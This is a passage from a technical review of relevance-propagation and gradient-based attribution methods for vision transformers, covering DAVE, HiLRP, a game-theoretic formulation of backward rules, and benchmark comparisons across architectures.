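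This is more direct evidence than a heatmap's match with an object, because the comparison is with measured effects on the model's output. The result also fits the mathematics of GELU. If an intervention changes z from 1 to 0, GELU's output falls by 0.84, which the LRP coefficient predicts exactly, while the gradient predicts 1.08. But if z rises from 1 to 2, the output rises by 1.11, and the gradient's prediction is closer than the coefficient's. Relevance patching's advantage therefore depends on which activations the researcher copies in, and the result for one task may not hold for others.

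### DAVE splits the true derivative

Wróbel, Gairola and colleagues (2026), in *DAVE*, derive similar rules without starting from conservation. They write each layer of a vision transformer as a matrix that depends on the input, multiplied by that input, plus a constant:

F(X) = L(X)X + B

The product rule splits the derivative into L(X) itself, which DAVE calls the effective transformation, and a term describing how L changes with X, which it calls operator variation. DAVE keeps the effective transformation and drops the operator variation, which it describes as the main source of instability.

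For GELU, L(X) contains the factors Φ(z). At z = 1, the slope of 1.08 splits into 0.84, which DAVE keeps, and 0.24, which it drops. For attention, L contains the attention weights, and for layer normalization it contains the division by the standard deviation. DAVE drops the variation of these terms and so treats them as constants, as the rules of Ali and colleagues do. For a ReLU, L is the ReLU mask, so DAVE's rule is the forward gate.

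The same layer can be split in different ways, depending on how it is written. The product x₁x₂ can be read as x₂ acting on x₁ or as x₁ acting on x₂, and each reading keeps a different part of the derivative. In attention, treating the weights as the operator and the values as the input is a natural choice, but the algebra doesn't require it.

The effective transformation still produces grid patterns, because the network cuts the image into square patches. Wróbel and colleagues therefore take 50 copies of the image, randomly flip them, rotate them by up to 20 degrees, shift them slightly and add noise, then compute the transformation for each copy. They realign the results with the original image, average them, and multiply the average by the image. Averaging should blur patterns tied to the patch grid and preserve those tied to the object.

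DAVE was tested on mosaics of four photographs, each from a different class. The test measured the share of each class's positive score that fell on the photograph of that class. A map that spread the score evenly would get 25%.

| Method | ViT-B | DeiT-B | DeiT-III-B | DINO-B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input | 32.7% | 30.3% | 30.0% | 33.3% |
| AttnLRP | 58.4% | 54.6% | 53.8% | 37.5% |
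| Chefer-LRP | 55.0% | 55.5% | 52.3% | 50.0% |
| DAVE | 60.2% | 63.5% | 65.8% | 51.3% |

Chefer-LRP, from 2021, weights the network's attention maps by their gradients. The four networks are vision transformers with the same basic design but different training.

This test requires class sensitivity, since a map identical for all four classes would average 25%. AttnLRP and DAVE therefore don't have the problem that made guided backpropagation maps nearly identical for different classes. The gradient scores barely higher than an even map. Wróbel and colleagues use only example pictures to show the separate effects of dropping operator variation and of averaging, so the scores don't establish which of the two improved the result.

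### Networks for which no rule exists

Newer vision transformers use operations that the original design lacks, and AttnLRP has no published rules for them. Swin computes attention only within small windows and merges neighbouring patches between stages. PVT shrinks the grid of keys and values, and EfficientViT replaces softmax attention with a linear form that takes less compute.

The two 2026 papers by Nishankar and their co-authors treat this gap differently. *Does Explainability Transfer?* reports AttnLRP for only one of its seven transformers and leaves the other six table cells empty. The AttnLRP software would run on those six networks, but it would use generic rules for their attention layers, so a poor score might reflect those rules instead of AttnLRP. Captum's implementation of LRP ran on none of the eight networks, including ResNet-50, because it rejects modules it doesn't support.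 Rejecting them is inconvenient but safer than returning the wrong map without an error.

*HiLRP* runs the generic extension to find out how it fails. The table gives the total relevance as a fraction of the logit, and the share of 100 images in which the highest-scoring pixel fell on the object.

| Network | AttnLRP extension: sum | AttnLRP extension: hits | HiLRP: sum | HiLRP: hits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
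| Swin-B | 3.08 | 0.98 | 0.77 | 0.96 |
| PVT-v2 | 0.00 | 0.80 | 0.38 | 0.98 |
| EfficientViT-B1 | 0.00 | 0.84 | 0.13 | 0.96 |
| EfficientViT-B2 | 0.00 | 0.93 | 0.35 | 0.97 |
| MaxViT-S | 0.00 | 0.89 | 0.16 | 0.96 |

The true derivative of a normalization layer produces these zeros, as in the example with (5, 2, −1). A single normalization layer that keeps its true derivative is enough to reduce the sum to zero, and the map still looks reasonable. Nishankar and colleagues found that this can happen by accident, because a widely used model library defines its own variants of normalization layers, and a replacement rule for the standard layer doesn't apply to them. Their software stops with an error if any normalization layer lacks its rule. Captum's guided backpropagation has no comparable check.

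HiLRP sorts every operation into one of four types. In linear layers, it distributes relevance in proportion to each input's contribution. It treats one factor as a constant in products, and the divisor or gate as a constant in normalization and gating layers. Operations that only rearrange numbers, such as cutting an image into windows, pass relevance along unchanged. In most linear layers, HiLRP gives positive weights extra influence through the gamma rule, which replaces each weight w with w + γw⁺, where w⁺ is w if it is positive and 0 otherwise. With γ = 0 this is the basic rule, and as γ grows it approaches the z-plus rule. HiLRP uses γ = 0.25, so negative weights still affect the result.

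HiLRP's pixel scores don't sum to zero, but their sum is still far from the full logit. On EfficientViT-B1 it is only 13% of the logit, so users can't read the scores as shares of the whole prediction. Nishankar and colleagues acknowledge this and claim exact conservation only at the token level. The hit rates are also weak evidence, because the objects in the test images are large and central, and a fixed central blob also scores very well.

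A comparison with Shapley values, estimated from 64 random orderings of the image segments, is more informative. On EfficientViT-B2, HiLRP's rank correlation with these values was 0.42, compared with 0.24 for the gradient and 0.08 for Grad-CAM. On Swin, HiLRP scored 0.53 and Grad-CAM 0.52, a difference well within the margin of error.

The two papers also disagree about why Grad-CAM fails on EfficientViT. *HiLRP* attributes the failure to a missing spatial feature map at the end of the network. *Does Explainability Transfer?* found that the map exists, with the same 7×7 grid as Swin's, but varies much less from position to position. The second finding is better supported because it comes from checking the network directly.

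The benchmark's main result is that a method's rank on one architecture poorly predicts its rank on another. The average rank correlation between two networks was 0.35, where 1 means identical rankings, and the correlation between ResNet-50 and EfficientViT-B2 was 0.17. The networks also differ in size, so architecture may not explain all of the disagreement. The average excludes AttnLRP, which can't be ranked on some of the networks because it has no rules for them. The benchmark didn't test guided backpropagation or deconvnet.

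### The backward pass as a game

*Playing the Network Backward* (2026) describes several backward rules as strategies in one game. Two players move from the output toward the input. At each unit, the current player either stops or continues to the layer below, and a negative weight passes the turn to the opponent. The score of an input is the total weight of the paths that arrive there on the first player's turn, minus the total for those that arrive on the opponent's turn. If both players stop at inactive units, which is an equilibrium, the scores equal the gradient.

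In the small network from the first section, S = 3h₁ + 5h₂ − h₃, with h₁ = ReLU(2x₁ − x₂) and h₃ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂). For the input (2, 1), the players stop at h₂ because it is inactive. Paths with a total weight of 6 reach x₁ on the first player's turn, and a path with a weight of 1 reaches it on the opponent's turn. For x₂, the totals are 0 and 4. Subtracting the opponent's total from the first player's gives 5 for x₁ and −4 for x₂, the same as the gradient.

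In a second version of the game, the players choose where to go next according to how much each lower unit contributed. This gives the alpha-beta rule. A temperature τ controls how strongly the players prefer large contributions:

probability of moving to unit i ∝ (contribution of i)^(1/τ)

With contributions of 3 and 1, the probabilities are 75% and 25% at τ = 1, which is the ordinary LRP split, and 90% and 10% at τ = 0.5. For attention and layer normalization, the game holds the attention weights and normalization statistics constant, as Ali and colleagues do.

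Choosing a backward rule in the game therefore means choosing a temperature and other settings, which were selected by searching for the best results. On ViT-B, the version tuned for localization was compared with the untuned alpha-beta rule and other methods, using 565 test images. Pixel flipping measures how far the network's output falls as the highest-scoring pixels are changed.

| Method | Share of map on object (higher is better) | Pixel flipping (lower is better) | Max Sensitivity (lower is better) |
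|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.411 | 8.08 | 1.290 |
| AttnLRP | 0.644 | 6.43 | 0.456 |
| Alpha-beta rule, τ = 1 | 0.509 | 6.97 | 0.166 |
| Tuned game, τ = 0.4 | 0.711 | 7.48 | 0.729 |

Tuning put more of the map on the object but made the map less stable and worse at identifying the pixels that affect the output. A map confined to the object can leave out background that the network uses. No single setting was best on all three measures, although all the settings were used to explain the same network.

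The game also provides a new version of the parameter randomization test, which compares both the maps and the probabilities of the paths that the players take in the trained and randomized networks. The distance between the two sets of probabilities is 0 if they are identical and 1 if the networks share no path. This distance rose sharply as soon as the last layer was randomized. The untuned alpha-beta map, however, still had a rank correlation of 0.454 with the original map after all of ViT-B was randomized, the highest of any method tested.

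This locates the loss of information in the step from paths to pixels, but the map that users see still fails the test. A large distance between paths is also easy to reach in a deep network, because the overlaps in each layer multiply. If the paths overlap by 0.9 in each of twelve layers, the total overlap is only 0.28.

### Whether a few rules are enough

*Always Keep Your Promises* (2025) argues that writing rules for whole modules is unsustainable because the number of module types is unlimited. Modules consist of the same elementary operations, such as multiplication and addition, so a rule for each operation would only have to be written once. HiLRP adds a simple proof that any combination of steps conserves relevance if each step does.

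HiLRP's four rules also ran, without any new ones, on CrossViT, a network in which two streams of tokens attend to each other, and on CLIP, where they explained the similarity between an image and a caption. This is good evidence that the rules cover other architectures, which makes users much less likely to receive an ordinary gradient labeled as something else.

But the rules still don't cover some layers. MobileViT-v2 normalizes over the whole image, so every position depends on every other. Nishankar and colleagues tried treating the mean as a constant, by analogy with their rule for layer normalization, but the maps located objects less well and conservation didn't improve. They also expect to need a fifth rule for state-space models, which pass information along a sequence through a recurrence instead of attention.

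Even where the rules apply, they leave choices open. HiLRP needs a smaller γ for the convolutions in EfficientViT than elsewhere, and Nishankar and colleagues acknowledge that γ affects localization on every network and that no theory determines its value. It is also unclear whether to hold attention weights constant or use AttnLRP's split. On ViT-B, the highest-scoring pixel fell on the object in 78% of images with AttnLRP and 70% with HiLRP, but on the closely related DeiT-B, AttnLRP scored 84% and HiLRP 90%. These differences could be partly chance, since the samples had about 100 images, and they give no reason to prefer one rule for all transformers.

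A small set of rules can therefore make a method run on most architectures, but conservation doesn't determine what those rules should be. For the product x₁x₂ at (2, 3), the scores (6, 0), (0, 6) and (3, 3) all add up to the output, but they divide it differently between the two inputs.
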